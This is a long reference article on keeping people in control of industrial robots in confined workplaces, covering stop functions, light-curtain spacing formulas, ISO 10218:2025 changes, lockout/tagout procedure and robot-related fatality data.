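# Human oversight of autonomous industrial robots in confined workplaces

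## Robots, confined workplaces and what counts as control

Human oversight of industrial robots means the ways people keep control of machines that work or travel near them. Some are formal, such as stop functions, locks, fences, remote supervisors and legal rights. Workers improvise others, such as a wedge under a wheel or a colleague who keeps watch. Oversight matters most where people have little room to get out of the way, as in fenced factory cells, mine tunnels, ship hulls and narrow warehouse aisles.

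A worker enters a robot cell, the enclosed or monitored area in which a robot works, including its fences, doors and sensors. The robot arm is still, and the worker reaches into its gripper while a colleague stands at the panel outside, close to the switch that powers the arm. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lists a similar case in its technical manual on robots, in which a worker accidentally tripped the power switch while a colleague was servicing the robot, and the arm struck the colleague's hand.

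People often enter cells, mostly for routine work. The Federal Register (2020), the US government's official journal, carries an application from Gestamp, a maker of car parts, about a laser-trimming cell that fills with dust, chips and slugs of cut metal. Gestamp says the laser would not work properly without frequent cleaning, so operators or maintenance staff go inside at the end of each shift and sweep for about 15 minutes. In a plant with three shifts, that adds up to about 45 minutes a day.

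*Robotics in the Workplace* (Hearl, Murashov and colleagues, 2021) models accidents with fenced robots as a fault tree, a diagram that joins causes by "and" and "or". An injury requires a person in the work zone and a sudden movement by the robot. That movement requires a live power supply and an unexpected start signal, which may come from human error or a fault in the controls. In this model, removing the person, the power or the signal prevents the injury. In real accidents, the person in the cell can also cause the signal. OSHA lists a case in which a service worker wiped a dirty sensor clean, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

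### Kinds of robot, and what "autonomous" means for each

An autonomous industrial robot here means a machine that does physical work or travels at a workplace without a person commanding each movement. Official statistics use a narrower definition. The industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (2026), follows the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and counts any "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". In practice, that is an arm that can move in at least three independent directions and that a technician can program for a new job. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that the world's factories had a record 5 million of them in operation in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Factories installed more than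 600,000 that year, 59 percent of them in China.

Most of these machines are fixed arms, which work from one spot behind a fence. For a fixed arm, "autonomous" usually means little more than unattended. A technician uses a teach pendant, a portable control unit, to lead the arm through the task and store the positions, which the arm then repeats. However, OSHA points out that the movements are predictable only while the workpiece and surroundings stay the same, that complex programs contain rare movements, and that one program can call up another with a different speed. Hearl and colleagues name familiarity as the greatest error of human judgment around robots, because people who have watched the same motion many times trust it to stay the same and stand where they should not.

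Only some robot arms compute their own movements. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) sorts robot control into five levels. The first four, from lowest to highest, are: fixed trajectories and simple triggers, programs that adjust to sensor readings, learned solutions for one problem on one machine, and broadly pretrained models that engineers can adapt with little effort. At the top would be generalist models that take on a new task from an instruction or a demonstration. The researchers, two of them at Siemens, checked 324 pretrained models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, with a language model helping to score them. Even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria. Robots that use AI to work independently are becoming more common, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics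 Trends 2026*, but the survey suggests that few of the pretrained models are ready for a production line. The level of control matters to a worker beside the machine because it determines how well they can predict its next movement from its previous ones.

Makers design collaborative arms, or cobots, to interact directly with people, often without a fence. A cobot's program may be as fixed as any other robot's, but the arm responds to people nearby. Hearl and colleagues describe SafetyEYE, a camera system that Pilz launched in 2007, which slows the robot when a worker approaches and stops it if the worker gets too close. OSHA warns that even robots that can lift only 3 kilograms may do very dangerous work. Such a robot could be holding a blade, for example.

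OSHA distinguishes between two kinds of driverless vehicles that move goods through factories and warehouses. Automatic guided vehicles follow a guide path, while mobile robots find their own way and can steer around obstacles. People can learn a guided vehicle's route and stay off it, but a mobile robot may take a different route each time. Some mobile robots also carry an arm. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) records 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025. That figure covers only a sample of 238 service robot suppliers and is not extrapolated to the whole industry, so the true number is probably higher.

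A mine loader is a low, heavy vehicle that scoops up blasted rock, carries it through a tunnel and tips it out. In automatic operation it drives the route by itself, but an operator in a control room often fills the bucket by remote control. The machine can take up most of the tunnel's width.

Humanoids are the newest kind of industrial robot. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* defines them as robots that look human-like and operate autonomously in surroundings built for people, with or without legs. But the International Federation of Robotics says that most current applications are specialized and often need a person to steer the robot remotely. Carmakers are each testing fewer than 100 humanoids. Cutting the power to humanoids that balance on legs can make them fall over.

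### Confined workplaces

A confined workplace here means any work area with little room to get out of a machine's way or few ways out. In the US, OSHA regulation 29 CFR 1910.146 defines a narrower term, "confined space", as a space that a worker can bodily enter and work in, that has limited ways in and out, and that is not designed for continuous occupancy. Access is "limited" if a person must crawl, climb, twist, squeeze through a narrow opening or follow a long path, or if the entrance could close and be impossible to open from inside. The space becomes a "permit-required confined space" if it also contains a recognized serious hazard, such as bad air, loose material that could bury someone, or walls that narrow and could trap someone. The employer must then post an attendant outside to monitor the people who go in.

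Many places where people encounter robots do not meet these tests. A warehouse aisle, however narrow, is a place of regular work, and according to OSHA's online advisor, the rule requires no action in spaces that people are meant to occupy continuously. Many robot cells have a level floor and a gate that a person can walk through. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the rule does not apply to shipyards, construction or agriculture, and a different agency regulates mines. Some overlap remains, since OSHA's *Confined Spaces* lists tunnels and equipment housings among its typical examples, and a worker beside a welding robot inside a tank could well be in a confined space in both senses.

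The reasoning behind the rule still applies to robots. When OSHA issued it in 1993, it explained that confinement can itself trap people, and can also keep them closer than they would otherwise be to hazards such as a mixer's moving parts.

The closer a person is to a moving robot, the less time they have to avoid it. That time is at most the distance between them divided by the robot's speed. OSHA's manual limits a robot to 250 millimeters per second while a technician programs it by hand, and at that speed an arm half a meter away takes two seconds to reach the technician. At 2 meters per second, a plausible speed in automatic operation, it takes a quarter of a second. People need about that long to begin reacting, and a robot still travels some way after it receives a stop command.

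A robot that strikes a person can crush them if there is a fixed surface behind them. In July 1984, as Hearl and colleagues recount, the rear end of a hydraulic robot pinned a die-cast operator with 15 years of experience against a safety pole. A coworker found the operator slumped but still upright, and the injuries were fatal. OSHA names two possible causes for what appears to be the same accident. The guarding let a worker walk in without triggering a protective stop, which is an automatic stop set off by a door or sensor, and the pole created a place where a body could be crushed. An analysis of 32 robot accidents from 1987, also in Hearl and colleagues, attributes 56 percent of the injuries to pinch points and 44 percent to impacts. Poor workplace design contributed to 20 of the accidents and human error to 13. The sample is small and old, but improving the robot alone would not remove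 crush points created by the workplace layout.

Machines also stand close to one another. OSHA notes that the reaches of neighboring robots can overlap, so one robot may hit a worker who is busy with another.

Racks, housings and bends in a tunnel keep the worker from seeing the machine coming, and keep the machine's sensors and a colleague at the panel from detecting the worker. Rock and steel weaken the radio signals that remote controls, video links and wireless stop devices depend on. A stop button helps only somebody who can reach it, and a worker pinned by a robot cannot reach a button beside the gate.

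Layout can reduce some of these hazards. Hearl and colleagues repeat older advice from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health to leave clear distances around all moving parts, put barriers between the robot and free-standing objects, light the area well and mark the robot's farthest reach on the floor. They think this advice is still valid for robots fixed in place. It helps much less with vehicles and mine loaders, which create a new pinch point at every wall they pass.

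### Human in the loop, human on the loop

Robots can also take people out of confined spaces. CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, describes a robot for welding in the narrow cells inside a ship's hull, which is smoky, uncomfortable work that shipyards wanted to stop doing by hand. A walking platform carries a light arm into the cell, a vision system measures the seams, and a person programs and supervises the robot from a console outside. The prototype could weld in a full-scale mock-up while controlled from outside, but it still needed improvements before a shipyard could use it.

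The person at that console is a human on the loop, meaning that the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. For example, a robot may halt at a jammed part and move again only after an operator confirms the next step. If the person does nothing because they are distracted, overloaded or cut off by a lost connection, the robot at the jammed part stays still, while the welding robot carries on.

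Engineers also use "human in the loop" more loosely, for systems that measure workers' fatigue or strain and adapt the work to it. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) surveyed this research in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* and found that workers almost never take part in the adaptive processes that affect their tasks. For example, a worker whose heart rate is fed into a scheduling program provides data but has no part in its decisions.

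Even in the strict sense, the terms don't specify which person holds the control. In the cell described at the start, the arm could not move until somebody switched on the power, so the colleague at the panel was in the loop but the injured worker was not.

### Five conditions of control

For that reason a place in the loop is a poor measure of control. Five conditions serve as the yardstick instead. They are this reference's own and come from no standard or law. The person at risk, or somebody acting for that person, has control of a robot if:

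1. the person notices the danger;
2. the person has the means to act, and permission to use them;
3. enough time remains for the action to work;
4. the machine reaches a safe state, in which it can no longer hurt anyone;
5. the machine stays in that state until everyone exposed is clear.

In the risk assessment method that OSHA reproduces, assessors rate each task by how severe an injury could be, how often the worker faces the hazard, and how well the worker could sense and avoid it. The last rating is related to control, but it accounts for whether the worker would notice the hazard and have time to avoid it, not whether the worker may stop the line without getting into trouble or whether a stopped machine stays stopped.

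The worker in the opening scene has almost none of this. An arm without power and an arm awaiting a signal can look exactly alike, and a worker who is reaching into the gripper is not watching the colleague's hand. The power switch is on the other side of the fence. The worker's hand is already at the machine, which leaves a gap of a few centimeters and almost no time to react. A stationary arm is easy to mistake for a safe one, but its power can return at a touch. OSHA warns that a hydraulic arm may also drop when it loses pressure.

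The possible causes that OSHA gives for the accident all concern the machine and its switch, not the injured worker's alertness. The switch was too easy to operate by accident, and turning on the power should not have made the robot move. Nobody had properly applied lockout, which means cutting a machine off from its energy and securing it in that state with a personal lock. If the worker inside had locked the supply and kept the key, the colleague could not have moved the arm by knocking the switch.

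## How protective and emergency stops work

A lock on the power supply protects a worker who fits it before going in. During production the robot needs power, so the people around it depend on stop functions, the parts of the control system that stop the robot when a sensor detects a person or somebody presses a button. To meet the third and fourth conditions of control, a stop function must act early enough and leave the robot harmless. Both depend on a chain of devices that ends at the robot's brakes.

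### One stop from start to finish

A light curtain in front of a welding arm is a row of parallel infrared beams between two posts. When an operator steps through the curtain and blocks a beam, the receiving post switches off two signals that it normally sends continuously. The robot stops whenever a signal is missing, so a cut cable or dead power supply stops it too.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) divides such a chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. The light curtain handles detection. A safety controller, an industrial computer that constantly checks itself for faults, compares the two signals and stops the robot if they differ, since one of them must be wrong. It also maintains the stop after the leg has left the beam, until somebody resets it.

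To stop the arm, the controller switches off two contactors, heavy electromagnetic switches wired in series in the motors' power line so that either can cut the power alone. A contactor's contacts can weld together with use, so the controller checks the position of both contactors and blocks the next start if one has stuck. On most industrial arms, electricity holds the brakes open, so when the power is cut, springs close them and the arm stops.

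In a cell that Ding and colleagues built at Siemens, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds to respond, the input module 4 to 10 and the controller 15 to 40, for a total of 30 to 61 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 5 to 10 centimeters in that time. A heavy arm at full speed may then need several tenths of a second to stop, so most of the delay comes from the arm's moving mass rather than the electronics.

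Other devices can start the same chain. A door switch detects when the gate is opened. A pressure mat reacts to weight, and Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, a set of workplace rules, calls for mats that respond in less than 100 milliseconds. A laser scanner sweeps a beam across the floor and measures the distance to the nearest objects. The choice of device matters most in a cell big enough to stand in. A light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it, so it misses someone who has already walked through and is standing beside the robot. A scanner aimed at the floor inside the cell detects that person for as long as they stay in its view.

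### Normal, protective and emergency stops

A normal stop ends work on purpose, for instance at the end of a shift. It should leave everything in order, with the gripper still holding its load. A protective stop is automatic, whereas an emergency stop requires a person to press a dedicated device, usually a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background.

According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the committees behind those standards, an emergency stop must end all hazardous machine functions, while a protective stop must end only those the designer has assigned to that protective device. A light curtain may therefore halt one arm and leave the conveyor or the next robot running. Someone who walks in and sees the nearest arm stop could easily assume the whole cell has stopped, which is dangerous where the reaches of two robots overlap.

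Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. The scheme comes from IEC 60204-1, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

In stop category 0 the control system cuts the power immediately, as in the welding cell. This needs no working software or motor drive, and the motors cannot restart while the contactors stay open. But only the brakes can then slow the arm, which may leave its programmed path as it stops, and a magnetic gripper drops its load when it loses power. OSHA considers electric robots faster and safer to stop in an emergency than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

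In stop category 1, the motors brake the arm first, and the control system cuts the power once the arm has stopped. A heavy arm often stops sooner this way, and it can stay on its path, which helps when a wall or another machine is close by. The drives have to work for a moment longer, so designers usually add a timer that cuts the power after a set delay, even if the arm is still moving.

Stop category 2 leaves the power on after the arm has stopped. It suits cells that people enter every few minutes, since the robot keeps hold of its load and can resume quickly. Because a fault could still move the arm, a separate safety function has to monitor it and cut the power as soon as it moves. Emergency stops may use only categories 0 and 1.

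None of the three frees a person the arm has already pinned. Brakes that lock when power is lost will hold the arm against the body, even though the stop has worked as designed. Both parts of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, contain a clause on moving the robot without drive power. People outside a tight cell need to know how to do this as much as where the stop button is.

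### How reliable the circuit is

Under ISO 13849-1, engineers grade a safety function by its performance level (PL), from a to e, based on the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it. Roughly, PL c allows up to 3 dangerous failures per million hours, PL d up to 1 per million and PL e up to 1 per 10 million.

Siemens publishes a worked example of an emergency stop that cuts the power through two contactors, and Ding and colleagues use its figures as a reference. They list the results under ISO 13849-1 beside those under IEC 62061, a parallel standard.

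| Stage | Parts | Dangerous failures per hour (ISO 13849-1) | Dangerous failures per hour (IEC 62061) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Input module, safety controller, output module | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Whole chain | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Under ISO 13849-1, the whole chain has a dangerous failure rate of about one in 136 million hours, or 15,500 years, of continuous running. Over 20 years of continuous running, the chance of a dangerous failure is about 0.13 percent. If all 5 million robots now in factories had a circuit this good and ran continuously, about 320 of the circuits would fail dangerously each year. Each failure would harm someone only if a person needed the stop before anyone noticed the fault.

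These numbers are low because everything that could fail dangerously has a second channel, and because the circuit's self-checks find at least 99 percent of dangerous failures in the button and the contactors. The main remaining risk is that a single cause, such as heat or a wiring mistake, disables both channels at once. The IEC 62061 calculation assumes that one failure in ten happens this way.

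The calculated failure rate of the same two contactors is five times higher under IEC 62061 than under ISO 13849-1. For the whole chain it is 1.7 times higher, at about one failure in 9,200 years. Both results still reach PL e or its equivalent, but the third digit means very little, and a designer could not use such figures to choose between two good circuits.

The calculation also starts only when somebody presses the button and ends at the contactors. It leaves out the brakes, but an arm with worn brakes can drift on for half a meter even when the circuit works correctly. The figure of 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ covers the button's contacts and wiring, and it would be the same for a button behind a stack of pallets. The 15,500-year figure doesn't account for whether a person in danger can reach the button or whether a colleague is there to press it.

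### How far away a light curtain must stand

A person who crosses a light curtain keeps moving while the robot stops. Designers therefore place the curtain far enough out that the robot is at rest before the person arrives. The traditional formula is

S = K × T + C

where S is the distance from the curtain to the nearest point at which the robot could hurt someone. K is the person's assumed speed, 1600 millimeters per second for walking and 2000 for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection until the danger has ended. C allows for the part of the body that gets through before the curtain reacts. Ding and colleagues give it as 8 × (d − 14), where d is the size in millimeters of the smallest object that the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects a finger 14 millimeters thick needs no allowance, while one with a limit of 30 millimeters needs 128 millimeters.

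If a fixed arm behind a light curtain that detects fingers comes to rest 0.4 seconds after detection, then K = 1600, T = 0.4 and C = 0, and the distance is 640 millimeters.

If the robot's danger zone measures 2 by 2 meters, a curtain along one side adds about 1.3 square meters to the floor area needed, or a third of the original area. Curtains on all four sides would increase the total from 4 to 10.8 square meters. A designer with only 400 millimeters to spare must get the stopping time down to 0.2 seconds, because the distance calculation uses the faster hand speed at short distances. In practice, the designer has to slow the robot, lighten its load, or replace the curtain with a fence.

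The formula is also out of date. ISO replaced it in November 2024, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current version:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

DDS, which replaces C, is the distance that a hand or body can reach past the device before it reacts. Z is a new term that covers factors such as measurement error, stray reflections and brakes that weaken with age. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* describes the same change. S must be at least 100 millimeters. T now consists of the response time of the safety devices, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. Anyone who measures T must do so ten times and use the highest value.

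For the arm in the example, K = 2000 gives 800 millimeters. Because this exceeds 500, the designer may still use walking speed, for which K × T is still 640 millimeters. But 640 is now the minimum, and any allowance for reach or worn brakes must be added to it.

The new edition also covers moving hazards. If the direction of a person's approach is unknown, designers add the distance the machine travels during T. This distance is the machine's starting speed multiplied by T, minus the distance saved by braking, plus the distance the machine could gain by accelerating before the control system responds.

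The distance calculation in the current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), does not account for people who run, jump or fall, so a worker who trips over a cable in front of the curtain can reach the robot before it stops. Where a whole person fits inside the protected space, designers must prevent a restart while someone is inside. If the calculated distance does not fit the site, they must change the safeguard or the machine.

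Part 2 of the robot standard (ISO, 2025) still refers to the 2010 edition, and for dated references only the edition named applies. A designer who follows the robot standard exactly would therefore use the old formula. The newer formula is safer because it includes an explicit term for brake wear.

### Robots that slow down and robots that may touch people

A fixed distance wastes space whenever the robot is moving slowly or working on the far side of its cell. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors continuously track where people are, and the robot slows down or stops before the gap becomes too small. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from ISO's guidelines for collaborative robots. The gap must be at least the sum of the distances the person and the robot cover while the robot reacts and stops, plus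 margins for reach and measurement error.

Suppose the robot moves toward the person at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, then brakes evenly to a stop in another 0.3 seconds. The person covers 0.64 meters in that time, as in the light curtain example, and the robot covers 0.25 meters, so the gap must be at least 0.89 meters before margins. If the robot moves at 250 millimeters per second and brakes equally hard, the minimum gap falls to about 0.31 meters. Slowing the robot shortens both its stopping time and its stopping distance, which makes the method attractive where space is short.

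Power and force limiting assumes that the robot will sometimes touch people, so designers limit how hard the contact can be. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad contact, such as with the side of the arm. The standard distinguishes between contact that only pushes a body part and contact that clamps it. Clamping deserves more attention in a confined workplace because there is often a wall or post behind the worker. Even a gentle squeeze that causes no injury can hold the worker there until someone moves the arm.

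Kim and colleagues, who work for the South Korean robot maker Neuromeka, tried a learned safety monitor on a working production line. An unfenced two-armed robot fitted cables into electric motors and soldered them. Workers approached every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and take away finished motors.

A laser sensor at one corner of the workstation measures the surroundings in three dimensions. Ten times a second, a neural network uses these measurements to estimate which parts of the space are occupied by something other than the robot. A slow-down zone extends 0.3 to 0.6 meters beyond the edge of the table. If an obstacle, such as a person, fills more than 0.1 percent of this zone, the robot slows to 70 percent of its normal speed. If an obstacle fills more than 0.1 percent of the inner stop zone, which covers the robot's working area, the robot stops. It resumes by itself after the person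 has left.

The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. To measure how much the safety rules slowed production, the researchers recorded the work on ten motors with people present and replayed it under different rules. The learned monitor added 9 percent to production time, compared with 23 percent for a conventional rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 meters of the table. People also have less reason to switch off a monitor that interrupts work less often.

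The evidence for safety is weaker. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim that it is certified. They trained the network on simulated scenes in which randomly moving boxes represented people, and on less than eight minutes of real recordings made with nobody present. They calculated that at 70 percent speed the arm could deliver 0.295 joules in a collision, which is below the thresholds they used for the hand, arms and chest but 2.7 times the threshold for the face. They consider contact with the head unlikely because the arm works between 0.9 and 1.2 meters above the floor, but a worker who bends over the table to load parts can bring their face down to that height. Slowing the robot to about 43 percent speed would meet the face threshold but would reduce output somewhat.

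The trial was also far too short to establish a failure rate. Even if the monitor missed nobody in those five hours, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that it fails less than about 0.6 times per hour. PL d allows no more than one failure per million hours. Certified systems meet this limit with duplicate channels and components whose failure rates are known, but engineers have no equally settled way to calculate how often a neural network will overlook a person. For now, a learned monitor makes sense as an addition to a certified stop.

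### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The robot standard changed in February 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the cell around it. Part 1 used to require just a few safety functions and now requires more than 20, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group and works for the robot maker Universal Robots, expects every manufacturer to have gaps to close.

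ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1, includes functions that limit a robot's stopping time and stopping distance. These limits keep a light curtain's position valid, since a distance calculated for a 0.4-second stop would be too short if a heavier load or a faster program lengthened the stop to 0.6 seconds.

Reliability requirements are also set differently now. The old standards required PL d, with duplicate channels, for nearly every function. Part 2 gives each function its own default level, which a designer can depart from by doing a fuller risk assessment. IBF Solutions lists PL d for a protective stop and PL c for an emergency stop. The stricter level for the protective stop fits its role as the main, automatic protection.

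A normal stop is now a separate safety function, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Where that button is the only convenient way to stop a robot, people will press it to clear a jam or start a break, and colleagues who hear it several times a day have little reason to pay attention.

Single point of control means that while a person controls the robot from one place, such as a teach pendant inside the cell, nobody can start it from another. The 2011 edition already had a similar rule for robots under pendant control. Part 1 now lists single point of control among the safety functions, and IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists a section on local and remote control among the additions to Part 2. The worker at the gripper lacked this protection when a colleague knocked the switch outside. The protection works only if the person entering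 the cell takes control first.

Cybersecurity is new in both parts. Someone with network access could endanger workers by raising a speed limit or shrinking a monitored zone, and the cell would look no different.

On September 7, 2026, the European Union listed the new edition in its Official Journal, so manufacturers who follow it can presume that they meet the legal safety requirements it covers. ISO specifies that Part 1 does not apply to robots made before its publication, which leaves out most of the robots now at work. Neither part covers the hazards of underground use or of a robot arm's travel on a mobile platform, so the new edition offers little help in the workplaces that are hardest to escape.

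### Why the emergency stop is a back-up

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015 edition), is the standard for emergency stops. It applies to nearly all machines but exempts those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Under the standard, the emergency stop supplements other protection. Ding and colleagues also treat it this way, relying first on the light curtain and the layout in their own cell.

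An emergency stop usually takes longer to trigger than a protective stop because a person has to press a button. If a colleague standing 3 meters from the button notices at once that an arm is heading for someone, they need about a quarter of a second to react and nearly 2 seconds to walk to the button. An arm moving at 1 meter per second travels about 2 meters in that time, and the robot then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. A light curtain would have triggered the same stop before the person came within the arm's reach. A button beside the colleague's hand removes most of this delay, but only while the colleague is standing there and watching.

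A worker in danger may be unable to press an emergency stop button. More buttons inside the cell would reduce the distance to the nearest one, but they would not help a worker whose hands are trapped or who has not seen the robot move.

People also need to know which control to press and what it will stop. In July 1981 Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. Newspaper accounts that December, which relied on factory officials, described a fence around the robot that would have cut its power if opened. Urada apparently climbed over it instead. He set the robot to manual but seems to have brushed against the switch that started it, and the arm pushed him against a gear-cutting machine. Other workers there could not stop the robot because they did not know how to operate it.

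## Keeping a stopped robot stopped: isolation, reset and restart

Urada's death shows why a machine must stay in its safe state until everyone exposed is clear, which is the fifth condition of control. Stop functions do little to meet this condition, because even a stop that cuts power to the motors leaves the control system able to restore it.

### Why a stationary robot can move

A robot that stands still in the middle of a shift is usually waiting for a signal, such as confirmation that the next part has arrived, a clamp has closed, or another robot has left a shared area. Anyone who goes in to fix the fault may well trigger that signal by clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor.

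The signal can also come by accident. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) published an investigation of a death in Nebraska in June 1999. At about 2:30 in the morning, a 23-year-old machine operator tripped a light sensor with his foot, and a computer-controlled platform came down and crushed his skull. In a case that OSHA's *Automotive Component Lubrication Robotics* uses for training, a worker freeing a jammed robot arm tripped an electric eye. The robot arm went through its cycle and injected grease into the worker's arm.

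### How many people die this way

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths in 26 years, the best-documented count so far. Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched the descriptions in the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. In 32 of the deaths, the robot was moving under its own power when it hit or trapped the person.

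At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was doing maintenance on the robot. The records describe the work for 17 of those deaths, and in 12 it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are small jobs that start when the robot has already stopped or somebody wants it running again.

The true share of cases involving maintenance is probably higher, since Layne could count maintenance only where the description mentioned it. It appears in 8 of 19 cases up to 2004 and in 16 of 22 (73 percent) after that. Some of the rise may be real, but the descriptions also became longer and more detailed, so the later figure may be closer to the true share for the whole period.

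The total is less certain. Layne believes the keyword search missed some deaths, and EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018) cites an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period. The two counts presumably use different definitions of a robot. For later years, OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists eight deaths under the keyword "robot" from January 2019 to February 2024, not counting one from natural causes. That is about 1.6 a year, the same rate as in Layne's study, but the list is incomplete and a robot may not have caused every death on it.

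Deaths stayed level while the number of robots grew, so the risk per robot has probably fallen. A drop in injury claims supports this. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, found 1,076 claims, and the yearly number fell by about half over the period. In about 85 percent of claims, the worker missed no more than a week of work.

### Lockout, step by step

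The US rule on lockout, 29 CFR 1910.147, covers servicing and maintenance during which a machine could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets out the full text, including the order of the steps. In a robot cell they work like this:

1. **Shut down.** The worker finds out which kinds of energy feed the cell, warns the people who work there, and stops the robot in the normal way.
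2. **Isolate.** The worker opens the main electrical disconnect and closes the valves for compressed air or hydraulic fluid. Only devices that physically block energy count. Push buttons and selector switches don't, because they merely send a request to the control system.
3. **Lock.** Everyone who will do the work fixes a personal lock, marked with their identity, to hold each device in the off position. Each keeps their own key.
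4. **Release stored energy.** Air stays in cylinders, charge stays in capacitors, and a raised arm can fall. The worker bleeds, discharges or lowers them, or holds the arm with a block or pin.
5. **Try to start.** The worker checks that the isolation has worked, typically by pressing the start button and confirming that nothing moves. This catches the wrong switch, or a second supply that nobody knew about.
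6. **Do the work.**
7. **Remove the locks.** The workers clear away tools and check that everybody is out. Each removes only their own lock, and they tell the others before anyone starts the machine.

The lock gives the person at risk a control that nobody else can override by mistake, and it doesn't depend on a colleague's memory or a clear view of the cell. An employer may remove an absent worker's lock only after verifying that the worker has left the site and trying to reach them, and must make sure the worker knows about the removal before they resume work there. If a switch cannot take a lock, the rule allows a warning tag, which does not physically hold the switch in place.

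When several people work together, each needs the same protection. A crew can lock the switches once, put the keys in a box, and have every member hang a personal lock on the box. The box stays shut until the last person has finished.

In June 2016 a machine operator and three co-workers entered a cell at Ajin USA, a car parts maker in Alabama, to clear a sensor fault. A robotic arm unexpectedly activated and struck the operator, who died the next day, according to the US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's decision in *Joon, LLC d/b/a Ajin USA*. OSHA's *Administrative law judge affirms citations* (2023) gives her age as 20 and the company's penalties as $1.3 million. If each of the four had put a personal lock on the robot's energy supply, the robot would have stayed still until they had all come out.

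People on different jobs can endanger each other in the same way. EHS Today describes an accident at Nissan a month later. A contract worker replaced a robot's motor while three technicians inspected a conveyor on the floor above. After finishing, the contract worker started the conveyor, and one technician lost three fingers. A lock placed by the technicians on the conveyor's supply would have prevented this. The rule also requires a site's employer and an outside employer to tell each other about their lockout procedures.

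Like the confined-space rule, the lockout rule leaves out construction, shipyards and mines, where escape is often hardest.

### The exception for minor servicing

Lockout takes time, and a robot may jam several times a shift. The rule therefore exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and other minor servicing during normal production, if the work is routine, repetitive and integral to that production and other measures protect the worker effectively. The employer has to prove that the exception applies, as OSHA explained in a 2007 letter. If the work fails any part of the test, the full procedure applies, according to OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout*.

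Robot troubleshooting fits this test badly. In the grease-injection case, OSHA concluded that unjamming did not take place during normal production, because the robot was shut down and not performing its task. Workers who clear the same jam every day will naturally think of it as routine, but that does not make it part of normal production. By the same reasoning, the end-of-shift sweeping in Gestamp's laser cell would probably fall outside the exception too, although it is routine and repetitive. Some faults can only be diagnosed with the power on, and many require the worker to stand where the robot moves.

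The employer in the grease-injection case argued that lockout was unnecessary because opening the cell's gate switched the machinery off. Restarting it required someone to close the gate and press several buttons, which the employer said a worker inside would have noticed. OSHA replied that the gate's interlock, which stops the machines while the gate is open, acted only on the control circuit and left the robot connected to its energy source. The employer also objected that lockout would erase the robot's memory. OSHA answered that the employer could rewire the robot or reload the program from another computer.

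A federal appeals court, ruling in a case against General Motors, disagreed with OSHA and held that the rule did not apply because the start-up steps, time delays and audible warnings gave workers enough notice. The rule covers only *unexpected* start-up, and a start with enough warning is arguably not unexpected. But a warning protects only workers who hear it, understand it and can get out in time, and someone wedged behind a fixture in a noisy cell may be unable to do any of these. The argument also depends on the start coming from the panel, whereas the worker in OSHA's example set off the arm from inside. OSHA expects cases like the General Motors one to be rare.

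Employers can often avoid the dispute by removing workers' reasons to enter. OSHA's letter, which concerned punch presses, suggests cameras for remote viewing and transparent barriers that let workers look closely while keeping their bodies out. A robot builder could likewise mount a sensor that needs frequent cleaning where a worker can reach it from outside the fence.

### Tests that need the power on

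After a repair, someone usually has to run the robot to see whether the fault is gone. The rule sets an order for this too. Workers must clear away the tools, get everyone out, remove the locks and run the test, then cut the power and lock it off again before anyone goes back in.

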